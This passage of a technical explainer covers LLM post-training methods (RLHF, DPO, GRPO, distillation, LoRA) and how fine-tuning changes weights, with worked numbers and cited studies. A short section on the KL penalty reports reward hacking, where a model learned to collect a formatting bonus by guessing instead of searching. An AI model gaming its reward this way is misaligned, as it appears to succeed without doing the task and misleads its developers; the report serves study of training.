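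Ouyang and colleagues also added a third term to the objective, the average log-probability of text from the pretraining data, to reduce drops in performance on public benchmarks. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. The three datasets together had only about 77,000 prompts.

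### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective with the KL penalty, which has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, so the formula is useless as a direct recipe. Solving it for the reward gives

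r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The reward model's loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

L = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

At the first step π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of "It is 408." and halves that of "It is 398.", the expression in the large parentheses becomes β × 2 ln 2, or about 1.39β. The loss falls to about 0.22 with β = 1, but only to about 0.63 with β = 0.1.

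The gradient raises ln π(y_w) and lowers ln π(y_l), scaled by a weight that starts at 0.5 and falls as the model shifts toward preferring y_w. In this example, the weight drops to 0.2 with β = 1 but only to 0.47 with β = 0.1, so a small β lets training move the model further from the original. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

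Both responses start with "It is", so those tokens have the same probability in each and cancel out of the loss. DPO therefore trains the model on where the responses differ, whereas the largest part of the SFT update came from the word "It". Because the DPO loss compares the two responses, it can fall even when the preferred one becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

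An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows how much the contrast between responses matters in DPO, where the preferred response evidently doesn't have to be good enough to imitate. The team's 7B model had an average test score of 70.3, and they took responses from the stronger Qwen3-32B, which scored 83.2. SFT on those responses lowered the 7B model's score to 64.5. The researchers conjecture that the responses were still worse than the SFT data the model had already seen. They then paired each response with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 35.1. DPO on these pairs instead raised the 7B model's score to 72.9.

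DPO datasets typically have tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. The final dataset for Olmo 3's reasoning models had 200,000. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 259,922 pairs for the Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, and 61,135 for the public dataset UltraFeedback. Ettinger and colleagues trained for one pass over the data and found that stopping early was important.

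### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

For questions with a definite answer, a program can replace the reward model. Each training example then contains a prompt and a way to check the result, such as the expected answer 408 or a set of tests for a piece of code, but no response to imitate.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the checker scores each one, and the advantage A of an answer is its reward minus the group's average. With four answers, the step might look like this:

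| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It is 408. | 1 | +0.5 |
| It is 398. | 0 | −0.5 |
| It is 418. | 0 | −0.5 |
| It is 408. | 1 | +0.5 |

The average reward is 0.5, so right answers get +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. InstructGPT used an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. The group average makes that network unnecessary.

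The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ )

The index i runs over the answers, t runs over the tokens of each answer, and N is the total number of tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip keeps that ratio within the two limits. At the first update every ρ is 1, and the gradient is the same as in SFT on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its advantage. This update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

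The limits matter when the program makes several updates from the same answers. *WildTrace* (2026), which trained Olmo 3 7B with eight answers per prompt, set the lower limit at 0.2 and the upper limit at 0.272. A token in a correct answer stops contributing to the updates once its probability has risen by 27.2 percent, and a token in a wrong answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

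If all four answers had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The checker also gives only one score for the whole answer, so if a page of faulty reasoning happens to end in the correct answer, 408, every token on the page gets an advantage of +0.5.

Some versions divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become ±1. Ettinger and colleagues left out this division because it inflates the advantages of very easy and very hard prompts. Chang and colleagues found another problem when the reward came from a judge model that gave partial credit. With 16 answers, a single answer that beats the others gets an advantage of 3.75 whether the margin is 1.0 or 0.1, so small grading errors count as much as real successes. In their comparison,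 the run without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every check.

RL datasets have fewer prompts than SFT datasets have examples. Olmo 3's reasoning models used 104,869 prompts and the Instruct version 171,950. The model must generate many answers to each prompt, which is slow. For the 32B reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much GPU capacity to generate answers as to train on them.

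DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known demonstration that this objective can work without SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

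The model's answers were hard to read, though, and some mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore started training the released DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between RL and SFT.

### When developers drop the KL penalty

A program that checks whether an answer equals 408 is accurate no matter how far the model has moved from its starting point. The main reason for a KL penalty is therefore weaker when rewards are checkable, and many developers have reduced or removed the penalty.

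DeepSeek kept a very small KL penalty for R1-Zero, with β = 0.001. It estimated the divergence from each sampled answer as π₀/π − ln(π₀/π) − 1, which is 0.19 for an answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model. Multiplied by β, this gives a penalty of about 0.0002, compared with advantages of around ±1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's changes but did not keep it close to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty from Olmo 3's RL stage and report that training stayed stable.

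In *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues chose β according to the reward. They set it to zero for mathematics and science problems and for most of the programming stage. For web search, where the judge model sometimes gave the same answer different scores, they used 0.001. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, rose from 0.72 to 0.94 with this setting, compared with 1.12 when β was zero.

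Reward hacking can also happen with checkable rewards. An early version of the search stage gave a bonus for putting a final answer in a box, and the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed it.

A developer can also limit the damage from an unreliable reward by using it only briefly. DeepSeek-R1's second RL stage had 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used rewards based on preferences, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. Even without a penalty, clipping and a low learning rate keep each step small, but they don't limit the total change over a long run.

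### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the checker with a teacher model. One example is just a prompt. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities q at every position of that answer. A common loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher at each position:

L = Σₜ Σ_v π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ln [π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

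The index v runs over the vocabulary. Some programs skip the inner sum and use only the token that the student wrote. Suppose the student writes "It is 398." after giving 398 a probability of 0.3, and the teacher gives it 0.01. That token then contributes ln(0.3 / 0.01) = 3.4 to the loss. The words "It is" contribute almost nothing if both models give them the same probability. The loss therefore shows which token was wrong, while RL would have given the whole answer a single value of −0.5.

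The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Ordinary distillation by SFT has the same limitation, but it trains the student on text the teacher wrote. In this method, the student gets feedback on its own text, including the kinds of errors a better model would never make. Cursor's hint method for Composer 2.5 is similar, with the model that sees the hint acting as the teacher.

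Because the teacher scores every token, distillation does not need a group of answers to compare. *Turing LLM Post-Training* describes separate reinforcement learning runs for mathematics, programming, instruction following and agent tasks, each with 16 answers per prompt. A distillation stage then combines the results, using 51,500 prompts with one answer each.

### A documented recipe from 2026

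Developers usually combine several of these methods. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* gives the data, rewards and results for each of its eight stages. Training starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight base model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token.

| Stage | Data | Reward | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.01 million examples | none | science questions (GPQA): 68.2 after |
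| Reasoning RL | 121,161 prompts before filtering | answer checkers | GPQA: 68.2 to 73.5 |
| Coding RL | 29,405 problems | program tests | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | about 27,000 prompts | rules and a judge model | MultiChallenge: 31.1 to 55.8 |
| General agent RL | about 2,000 tasks | state of a simulated system | Tau2-Retail: 74.0 to 83.8 |
| Coding agent RL | about 4,000 tasks | program tests | SWE-bench Verified: 65.6 to 67.8 |
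| Search agent RL | about 2,200 questions | judge model | BrowseComp: 34.2 to 37.2 |
| RL from a preference model | 75,815 prompts | reward model | Arena-Hard creative writing: 38.6 to 53.0 |

SFT used more compute than anything else the team could account for, at about 13 days on 512 GPUs. The resulting model already scored higher on mathematics and instruction following than the version of GLM-4.5-Air that the original developer had released after its own RL, though it scored lower on GPQA.

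The order of the RL stages depends mostly on how easily the model could exploit the reward. Answer checkers come first and the reward model comes last, so training under the least reliable reward is short. Chang and colleagues admit that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, and the order of the stages is probably one of them. No stage uses DPO because the team preferred to score the model's current responses rather than use a fixed set of pairs. Olmo 3 uses DPO between SFT and RL. In a single-run comparison, its 7B model averaged 74.1 with all three stages and 71.9 without DPO.

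### Imitation and reweighting

SFT trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote, while RL changes how often the model produces what it can already write. Wang and colleagues call SFT off-policy and RL on-policy. The table shows how each method changes the scores of the possible numbers after "It is". The DPO column is for the first step with β = 1, and the RL column averages over the four sampled answers.

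| Number | Probability | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| 398 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.125 |
| 418 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.125 |

All three methods favour 408. If the model had given 408 a probability of only 0.001, the SFT push on it would rise to 0.999, nearly the maximum, because the SFT data supply the answer and the push is strongest on unlikely tokens. RL can reward 408 only after the model has written it. With 16 samples, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 percent, and otherwise the step does nothing. DPO is in between because the preferred response can come from any source, but the push depends on comparing it with another response.

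RL should help most on prompts the model sometimes gets right, and developers already select their data this way. When Chang and colleagues tested a model eight times on each search question, it never solved 15.5 percent of the questions and always solved 31.4 percent. They kept only the questions it solved in one to three of the eight attempts. SFT usually comes before RL for the same reason, since it makes early successes more common and puts answers in a form that a checker can read.

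Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction more directly in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. When they used RL with checkable rewards on a mix of easy and hard reasoning problems, performance improved mainly on the easy ones. In a smaller experiment, they pretrained an image classifier on data in which some classes were rare, then trained it further with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer RL took to learn the rare classes.

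Reweighting should also help more with a single attempt than with many, because many attempts already give rare correct answers a chance to appear. In Rufus-Air's coding stage, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose by 7.3 percentage points, while the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 2.3. Part of that gap arises because the second figure started at 85.1 percent and could not rise as far. Failures fell by 23 percent with one attempt and 15 percent with eight, a smaller difference that still fits the prediction.

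However, "reweighting" describes one training step better than a long run. After each update, the model samples from its new probabilities, so an answer that was very rare at the start can become common enough to reward, and then its variations can become common too. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent took more than ten thousand such steps. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that training on hard problems most expanded the range of problems a model could solve, although the average gains were modest. Long training on hard problems could also hurt performance on easy ones.

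The contrast implies that SFT can teach a wider range of behavior but depends more on its data. SFT can teach a fact or a format that the model would almost never produce on its own. It can also replace good behavior with worse, as when Olmo 3's score fell after it was trained to imitate Qwen3-32B. Responses unlike those the model would normally produce should change it the most, which is why Wang and colleagues gave less weight to unlikely tokens.

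The source of the training text matters more than whether the method is called SFT or RL. A developer can sample answers from a model, keep the correct ones and use them for SFT, which brings SFT much closer to RL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek did this partway through training R1, as part of a mix of about 800,000 examples. The main remaining difference is that SFT on correct answers doesn't push the model away from wrong ones, which can be the majority. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) built SFT datasets to match the number of answers in an RL run, with 39,623 correct answers and 98,641 wrong ones. Ordinary SFT would have to discard the 71 percent that were wrong, while RL can learn from them whenever the same prompt also produced a correct answer.

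## How fine-tuning changes the weights

Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones gives the weight update, ΔW = W′ − W. For an input vector h, the fine-tuned matrix computes W′h = Wh + ΔWh, the original output plus a correction. Researchers who have both sets of weights can therefore study a fine-tuning run without seeing its data.

### Three measures of a weight update

A weight update ΔW can be small in magnitude, in the share of weights it changes, or in rank. Magnitude usually means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The share of weights changed is the fraction of entries in ΔW that aren't zero. Many papers instead report the share left unchanged and call it sparsity. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction ΔWh can point as the input h varies.

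Three updates to a 4 × 4 matrix show that these measures can come apart:

| Update | Norm | Weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in each diagonal position | 0.02 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.005 in every position | 0.02 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in a single position | 1 | 6.25% | 1 |

The diagonal update adds 0.01h to the output, and this change can point in any direction because h can. The update with 0.005 everywhere adds the same number to all four outputs, so the change it makes always lies along (1, 1, 1, 1). This update has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero update, even though it changes every weight. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing only the diagonal, which holds 0.024 percent of the weights, gives a full-rank update.

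A very weak direction also adds as much to a matrix's rank as a strong one. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. An update with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.000001 has full rank, although nearly all of its effect is in one direction.

The updates to all of a model's matrices, written as one long list of numbers, form a task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023) and found that adding the task vectors of several models fine-tuned from the same original could give one model several skills, while subtracting a task vector could weaken a skill. If one run raised a weight by 0.002 and another lowered it by 0.001, the combined model's weight is 0.001 higher than the original.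 But the network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so adding the updates doesn't always combine the skills fully.

### How many weights RL and SFT change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public models before and after reinforcement learning (RL), in which it includes DPO and other forms of preference tuning. It reports that RL changed only 5 to 30 percent of the weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, 14 percent of the weights differed from the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed 85 to 94 percent of the weights in the models the researchers checked.

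The RL updates were sparse but nearly full-rank. In four models, the update matrices had, on average, 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum rank. The changes were spread fairly evenly over layers and matrices, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed.

The team then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an RL algorithm called PRIME, and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The repeated runs scored higher on average, with 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. At least 90 percent of the final weights matched those of the unfrozen runs to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The 0.0001 match is weak evidence, because at these runs' learning rate of 0.0000005 a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. Most of the original model's weights would probably pass the same test.

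Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write itself. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent. The KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8 percent unchanged with it and 68.8 percent without).

These results suggest that SFT normally changes most weights, but Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) got much lower figures in *TopoTuner*. They ran full fine-tuning with SFT for six passes over GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems. This changed 15 percent of the weights in Qwen3-8B-Base, 28 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 31 percent in Mistral-7B. Across their four datasets, the range was 8 to 35 percent, about what Mukherjee and colleagues found for RL.

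### Rounding a weight of 0.01

Much of this disagreement comes from bfloat16, the 16-bit number format most developers use to store and run language models. It uses one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the fraction, so there are 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next.

A weight of 0.01 lies between 2⁻⁷ (0.0078) and 2⁻⁶ (0.0156). The spacing between available values in this range is 2⁻⁷ / 128 = 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.000061. The nearest values are 0.009949, 0.010010 and 0.010071, so 0.01 is stored as 0.010010. An update changes this stored value only if it is larger than half the spacing, about 0.0000305.

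At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is common for RL, one Adam step moves a weight by only about a tenth of the change needed. What happens next depends on the training program:

- Many programs keep a second copy of the weights in the much finer float32 format and round it to bfloat16 only for the forward pass. Small steps add up in this copy, and after 11 steps in the same direction the rounded weight jumps to 0.010071.
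- If the program keeps only the bfloat16 weight, every step rounds back to 0.010010. The weight never moves, however long training lasts.

Larger weights need larger updates to change their stored values, because the spacing between bfloat16 values grows with the size of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each reinforcement learning step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 percent kept the same bfloat16 value. They calculate that the size of the weights alone would leave 95 to 98 percent unchanged.

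In RL, the GPUs that generate answers need the new weights after each update. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the values that had changed, which cut the data for a 7B model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The receiving GPUs still got exactly the same weights as if the full model had been sent.

### Why the counts disagree

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This is a poor test for small weights because adjacent bfloat16 values near 0.001 are only 0.0000076 apart, so a stored weight can change and still count as unchanged. For one model trained with PPO, the share counted as unchanged drops from 81 percent to 52 percent when the tolerance is 0.00000001 instead. At this stricter tolerance, training changed between 12 and 50 percent of the weights in the 12 models they list. Even at the looser tolerance, training changed 47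 percent of the weights in one of those models, which is above the 5-to-30-percent range.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance that grows with the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored bfloat16 values differ. They still found a large gap between RL and SFT:

| Source | What counts as a change | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | more than 0.00001 | 85–94% | 4–47% |
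| Zhu and colleagues | a different bfloat16 value | 81–99% | 8–64% |
| Erol and colleagues | more than 0.000001 | 8–35% | not tested |

The 62 and 64 percent figures for RL come from two long runs on a 1.5B model, at least one of which lasted more than 3,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share level off at around 20 percent in one run, but it can evidently go higher.

The threshold can't explain the low figures from Erol and colleagues, because theirs is stricter than Mukherjee's and should detect more changes. A likelier explanation is that small updates were lost to rounding during training. Erol and colleagues list bfloat16 as their training precision. If their program kept no float32 copy of the weights, the learning rate they used for Llama, 0.00002, could change only weights smaller than about 0.0078 in magnitude. In a matrix whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard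 deviation of 1/64, about 38 percent are that small. For Qwen on three datasets, they used half that learning rate, which lowers the limit to 0.0039 and the share to 20 percent. The measured figures, 22 to 31 percent for Llama and 8 to 13 percent for Qwen on those datasets, are below these ceilings and fall with the learning rate as expected.

Mistral had the lowest learning rate of the three models but the largest share of changed weights. This could be because Mistral's weights are unusually small. Mukherjee's data also suggest this. For three models based on Mistral, the stricter tolerance lowers the unchanged share by 28 to 30 percentage points, compared with 5 to 7 points for two similar models based on Llama 3.

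### Whether rounding explains the sparsity of RL

Zhu and colleagues showed that much of the sparsity in RL weight updates depends on the numerical precision used to store the weights. Most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite research in which it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in float32. RL therefore leaves most of the stored bfloat16 values unchanged, even though the underlying updates are not sparse.

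However, they argue that rounding only makes a real pattern more visible. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, while chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows and columns of the matrices. They also rotated matrices in some layers without changing the network's output. The overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates.

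Rounding could produce some of this overlap, because the same small weights are the easiest to change in every run. Neither the comparison with chance nor the rotation result rules this out, since the chance baseline doesn't account for weight size and a rotation changes which weights are small.

The singular values are better evidence, since they describe the whole matrix instead of single entries. SFT rotated the strongest directions of each matrix much more than RL, which barely rotated them. This was also true of two 14B models with similar mathematics scores, one trained with SFT and the other with RL.

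Even in this comparison, part of the difference may come from the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL usually needs a lower rate than SFT, and their own RL runs became unstable above about 0.000005. An experiment with the same learning rate and number of steps for both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the objective. Typical RL runs do make smaller changes than typical SFT runs, but the share of changed weights is a crude measure of how much smaller.

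### Where in the network the changes are

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) adapted a small Qwen model to Tibetan through continued pretraining on 200,000 texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples. They measured the norm of the weight update in each of 435 components. The largest changes were in the two matrices that convert between tokens and vectors, followed by feed-forward matrices in the middle and later layers.

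That result is plausible for a new language, because the vectors for Tibetan tokens probably had little training before fine-tuning. But the raw norm of a change also tends to grow with the size of the matrix. In K2-Horizon's 7B model, each vocabulary matrix has 61 times as many weights as a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix. If every weight changed by the same amount, the norm of the change would be about 7.8 (√61) times as large for the vocabulary matrix.

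Continued pretraining changed the weights by an average norm of 2.29, and SFT changed them by a further 0.36. The researchers conclude that SFT refined the earlier changes without overwriting them, partly because the sizes of the changes in the two stages were almost perfectly correlated across components. This correlation is weak evidence, since two updates can be equally large in the same layers and still point in different directions. The smaller change during SFT is also unsurprising, because that stage used half as many steps and a fifth of the learning rate.

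Studies of other models differ on where the weights change most. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RL made most of its changes in the intermediate layers, while SFT also changed the output matrix considerably. Mukherjee and colleagues found RL's changes spread evenly across layers. Erol and colleagues compared the four attention matrices and found that the largest relative changes in Llama and Mistral were mostly in the value and output matrices, which carry information between positions, while those in Qwen were mostly in the query and key matrices, which determine which positions match.

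### How LoRA works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank of the update ΔW from the start by writing it as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If ΔW has rank r, each of its columns is a mixture of the same r vectors. These vectors are the columns of B, and each column of A contains the amounts used to mix them into the corresponding column of ΔW, so ΔW = BA. For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, B has size d_out × r and A has size r × d_in.

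LoRA freezes W and trains only A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39 percent as many. The count grows in proportion to the rank:

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Compared with the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| 32 | 262,144 | 1.6% |
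| 512 | 4,194,304 | 25% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the first forward pass gives exactly the original model's output. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, the chain rule gives (α/r)GAᵀ as the gradient for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A. At the first step, the gradient for A is zero because B is zero, so only B changes. As B grows, changes to A start to affect the output too.

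The constant α sets the scale of the update and is often 32. BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, one for each column of B and matching row of A, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Averaging keeps the first updates about the same size at any rank, so a developer can change the rank without searching for a new learning rate.

LoRA saves a lot of memory because the optimizer keeps running averages only for A and B. It saves less computation because it skips only the gradient on W, which accounts for a third of the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token, and adds a little work for A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, LoRA uses 67 percent of the computation of full fine-tuning.

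After training, a developer can either add (α/r)BA to W, which gives a model of the same size and speed as the original, or keep A and B separate as an adapter. With separate adapters, one server can hold a single copy of the original model and switch between many adapters for different customers.

A merged LoRA update typically changes nearly every weight in the matrices it applies to. Erol and colleagues applied rank-16 LoRA to the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which hold about 1.342 billion weights. Training on GSM8K changed 1.341 billion of them. LoRA's updates are dense and low-rank, while full fine-tuning with RL tends to give sparse updates of nearly full rank.

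### Intrinsic dimension

One reason to expect a small add-on to work is that fine-tuning may need far fewer adjustable numbers than the model has weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is a measure of how few. To find it, researchers freeze the original weights θ₀ and train only a short vector z, with

θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix that turns the few numbers in z into changes to all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that reaches a chosen level of performance, usually 90 percent of what full fine-tuning achieves. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer applied this test to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021). For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, a z of 200 numbers was enough on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

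P spreads each of the 200 numbers over the whole network, so the weight update itself can have many more than 200 nonzero entries, and its rank need not be 200. The result is for one simple classification task, and harder tasks can need many more numbers.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the documentation for the company's fine-tuning service, similarly treats the low rank as relatively unimportant and describes LoRA as a random projection of the weights that happens to be efficient to compute. On this view, the number of trainable values matters more than the shape of the update.

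### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tested a range of learning rates for each setting so that a badly chosen rate would not skew the comparison.

The main SFT runs made one pass over a set of general instructions and a set of worked reasoning problems. At high ranks, LoRA's loss followed almost the same curve as full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, the curves matched at first, then LoRA learned more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened, which suggests that the adapter was running out of capacity.

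The *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule for SFT: the adapter should have at least as many trainable parameters as there are response tokens in the data. For Llama-3.1-8B, rank 32 gives about 88 million parameters, enough for 88,000 responses of 1,000 tokens. Rufus-Air's SFT stage computed the loss on 27 billion tokens. By this rule, an 8B model would need a rank of almost 10,000 for that much data, but its 4,096 × 4,096 matrices can't have a rank above 4,096. LoRA is therefore a good substitute for full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but not for large SFT runs or long continued pretraining.

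LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning with large batches, and a higher rank didn't help. It learned less when applied only to the attention matrices, which is where the original LoRA paper recommended using it. An attention-only adapter with 250 million trainable numbers did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million. Erol and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention, which may have put it at a disadvantage in their tests.

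In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning (a fit across 14 models gave 9.8). For runs under about 100 steps, the ratio may be closer to 15. Thinking Machines has no good theoretical explanation for the difference. It has probably made LoRA look worse than it is, because people who switch from full fine-tuning often keep their old learning rate.

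The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in these results. But it describes the set-up in detail and reports the cases in which LoRA performed worse.

### Why rank 1 can be enough for RL

In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected small ranks to work because RL gives the model very little information per answer.

In a simple RL algorithm, the update from one answer is the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. Because the model wrote the answer itself, only the advantage contains new information about what the reward favours. If the answer can only be right or wrong, the advantage provides at most 1 bit, and less when the outcome is predictable. For a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time, an answer provides 0.08 bits on average.

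One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost 20 times that maximum.

SFT provides far more information, because the model is trained to predict every token in a response. At a typical loss of about 1 bit per token, 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens contain 10 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter can hold. That total is an upper limit on what the model needs to store, since it can learn the task without memorizing every response.

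By this argument, a rank-1 update should have enough capacity for RL, but training might not find a good one, because even one bit of information about the reward could require a complicated change to the network. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence, though they cover mathematics problems and runs much smaller than the largest RL runs. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million training answers provided at most 5.3 million bits of information about the reward.

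Rank 1 is enough even though full fine-tuning with RL produces updates of nearly full rank. These findings are compatible because many different updates can lead to the same behaviour, and full fine-tuning does not restrict the update to low rank. Exact rank also counts even the weakest directions, and rounding alone can create thousands of these because it adds a slightly different error to each weight.

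Zhu and colleagues explain the success of rank 1 differently. They argue that RL mostly leaves a matrix's strongest directions unchanged, and that a small adapter can approximate the modest changes RL makes elsewhere. They tested this with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its adapter in the strongest directions. Over 200 steps of RL, PiSSA did not clearly outperform ordinary LoRA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates.

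### Different weights behind similar scores

Two fine-tuned models can do equally well on a task and still have very different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. The strongest directions closely resembled the original model's after full fine-tuning, but LoRA produced some that were unlike any in the original, which the paper calls "intruder dimensions".

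A low-rank update makes intruders more likely because it puts the whole change into a few directions, which can then become stronger than the original ones. Full fine-tuning can spread a change of the same size over thousands of directions, so none stands out. In the LoRA runs, the intruders grew stronger and kept changing direction as training went on. Intruders also appeared in four other versions of LoRA.

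Rank also mattered here. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics at rank 2,048, the matrices had no intruder dimensions and looked much like those from full fine-tuning. But at that rank, A and B together have as many entries as a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, so LoRA no longer reduces the number of values to train.

These findings are consistent with *LoRA Without Regret*, which measured how well models learned the task they were trained on. An intruder dimension may have little effect on that task but change the output for other kinds of text. Equal scores on the new task therefore can't show that LoRA and full fine-tuning preserve the original model's other abilities equally well.

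## What fine-tuning adds, brings out and erases

Fine-tuning can give a model a new ability, bring out one it already had but rarely showed, or destroy one. Researchers call the second effect elicitation, and many think fine-tuning does little else.

### The argument from LIMA

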